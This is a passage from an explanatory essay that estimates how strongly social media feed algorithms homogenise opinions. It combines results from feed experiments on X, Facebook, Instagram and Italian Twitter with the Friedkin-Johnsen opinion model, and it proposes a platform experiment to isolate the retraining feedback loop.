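This result is evidence that platforms influence opinions, but not that they homogenise them as perfect prediction does. The algorithm moved the average opinion by promoting conservative posts and demoting those from traditional media, whereas perfect prediction mainly narrows the spread of opinions.

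In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to re-rank the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers as they browsed over ten days. The re-ranking targeted only posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, and showed volunteers either more or fewer of them. Exposure to these posts immediately increased sadness and anger, and the change in exposure altered affective polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect from the whole algorithm, perhaps because it changes many things at once. Ten days is too short to show whether the feelings last.

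Other studies found changes in content without changes in opinion. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) had people use X's algorithmic and chronological timelines for a week and found that their attitudes changed less than their behaviour. The best-known null results come from a collaboration between academics and Meta, published in 2023, that studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one substantially changed the political content people saw and reduced the time they spent on the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarisation. Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of YouTube's algorithm found little evidence of filter bubbles.

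### From effect sizes to β

A feed doesn't display a number, so to estimate β from its effect, we have to assume how far its content is from people's own opinions. Suppose the posts X's algorithm added were, on average, one standard deviation more conservative than the people who saw them. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would then be 12 per cent of that distance, which suggests a β of 0.12. If the posts were closer to people's own views, β would be higher.

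This estimate may be too low, because participants spent seven weeks talking to friends whose feeds hadn't changed and who pulled them back. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, someone with α = 0.5 and many such friends keeps only about half of any shift in their starting opinion, so a measured shift of 12 per cent would correspond to a β of 0.24.

The next table gives the results of putting these values into the formula from the section on perfect prediction, assuming that everyone has the same β and an α of 0.5. The results are for a part of the disagreement that discussion without a platform would halve. In the chain of A, B and C, this part is the gap between A and C, who start 1 apart.

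| Where the value of β comes from | β | Gap left between A and C |
|---|---|---|
| No platform | 0 | 0.50 |
| Prediction from a "test version" | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| X's algorithm, under the assumptions above | 0.12 to 0.24 | 0.47 to 0.43 |
| Altered predictions for jokes | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Illustration in the earlier sections | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Centre of Wu and colleagues' simulations | 0.9 | 0.09 |

With the β measured for jokes, the loop removes about a fifth of the disagreement that discussion would have left, and with a β of 0.1 it removes a twentieth. Near-consensus would require a β much larger than any measured in these experiments. The measured effects therefore imply little homogenisation, unless they accumulate in a way that a constant β doesn't capture.

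### Could short experiments miss a slow loop?

In Wu and colleagues' model, experiments that last only weeks can still rule out a strong loop that builds up over many retrainings, as long as people return to the same innate opinion each day. The loop is slow only when β is close to 1. With β = 0.35, three retrainings bring predictions more than nine tenths of the way to their limit. If β were close to 1, people would respond strongly to the very first prediction, and the rating experiments would have detected that.

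The objection is stronger if people don't return to their innate opinions. X's algorithm produced a shift of 12 per cent in 50 days. If β is 0.12 and innate opinions never change, the effect had probably levelled off within days and would still be 12 per cent after a year. If people instead move a fixed share of the remaining distance each day and keep what they have moved, that share is about 0.26 per cent, and after a year they would have moved 61 per cent of the distance. A survey after seven weeks can't distinguish these two cases.

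Gauthier and colleagues' second experiment gives some evidence for the second case. If people returned to their innate opinions once the influence stopped, switching the algorithm off should have undone at least part of its effect, but it didn't. The researchers' explanation is partly that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts still appeared in the chronological feed. In the terms of the previous section, the platform had changed the influence matrix, and switching off the predictions didn't change it back. Another explanation is that the two groups weren't alike. The algorithmic feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed were a minority who may respond differently.

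This also weakens the null result from Facebook and Instagram, since that experiment only switched the algorithm off for people who already had it. The algorithm may have had no effect, or its effect may have lasted after it was switched off.

The null results are compatible with a weak loop, or with influence that people retain, but they are hard to reconcile with a strong loop of the kind Wu and colleagues simulate if it stops when the feed changes. Suppose everyone on a platform has β = 0.9 and α = 0.5, and one person stops receiving predictions. If the opinions of that person's friends average to the population mean, the person's opinion would move from 9 to 50 per cent of its innate distance from the mean. Within days, the views of people whose feeds had changed would be more than five times as spread out as everyone else's. An effect that large would be hard to miss in a survey of political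 attitudes, even though these studies were designed to measure averages and the gap between parties rather than the spread of opinions.

### Could changing one person's feed understate the effect?

Experiments usually change the feeds of a few thousand people scattered across a platform with millions of users. Their friends still see the old feed, which limits how far the participants' opinions move. If the platform changed everyone's feed in the same way, friends would move too, and the effect would be larger. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, for people with many friends, the change when everyone's feed changes is about 1/(1 − α) times the change measured in an experiment on scattered individuals. That is twice as much for α = 0.5 and ten times as much for α = 0.9. The 0.12 on X would become 0.24 in the first case and 1.2 in the second, though 1.2 is possible only if the algorithm's posts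 were on average at least 1.2 standard deviations from people's own views.

Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, looked for effects on whole networks using a model fitted to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. The data record how often users retweeted politicians and news outlets. One set of the model's parameters describes which posts users see, and another describes how likely they are to retweet them. The model predicted each month's retweets better than repeating the previous month's did, except in March 2020, when the pandemic reached Italy.

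Pisani and colleagues then simulated a chronological feed for everyone. Users spread their attention over more sources in every month than they did under the fitted algorithm, and the sources' audiences overlapped more across political groups. Engagement fell modestly. Two interventions, warning users about manipulation in advance and prompting them to think about accuracy, barely changed how separate the audiences were. The researchers conclude that individual experiments aren't designed to detect such effects.

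The simulation supports that point only for audiences, because its users have retweeting habits but no opinions. What politicians and outlets post is an input that doesn't respond to users. The model also predicted audiences that were more separate than the real ones. A feed that mixes audiences could reduce polarisation later, because opinions in the previous section's models depend on links between groups, but the simulation doesn't test this.

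### An experiment on the loop itself

Feed experiments compare one feed with another, so they measure the platform's influence as a whole. Measuring the feedback loop alone would require keeping the initial influence the same and removing only the feedback. A platform could do this by dividing its users into communities with few links between them and randomly assigning half of the communities to each condition. It would retrain on new opinions as usual in one half and keep choosing content from its first predictions in the other. Any difference in the spread of opinions would then come from retraining.

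In the chain with α and β at 0.5, frozen predictions equal to the innate opinions would leave a gap of 0.5 between A and C every evening, while retraining would bring the gap to 0.33. If people's opinions were independent and followed a bell curve, reliably detecting this difference would take about 50 people in each half. With a β of 0.1, the gaps would be 0.5 and 0.47, and detecting the difference would take about 2,700 people in each half. Friends' opinions aren't independent, so a real experiment would need many more people, and enough separate communities to compare.

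The platform would also need to survey opinions repeatedly, without showing people its prediction first, because its own data could contain the reporting effect found in the comedy experiment. It could measure each person's β by making small random changes to some predictions, as in the joke experiment. A break from the platform at the end would show whether people return to their innate opinions or keep what they have absorbed. The length of the study should depend on the number of retrainings. At β = 0.9, cutting the gap to the limit tenfold can take 22 retrainings, which is three weeks if the platform retrains daily and five months if it retrains weekly.

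Platforms have run large enough experiments before. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used a control group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had long kept on a chronological feed without personalisation. It found that the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. The study measured how far politicians' posts reached, not what users came to think. Regular opinion surveys of the same accounts could have shown whether the algorithm's effects on opinion kept growing, but they couldn't have isolated the feedback loop, because the control accounts were scattered among users whose feeds the algorithm ranked as usual.
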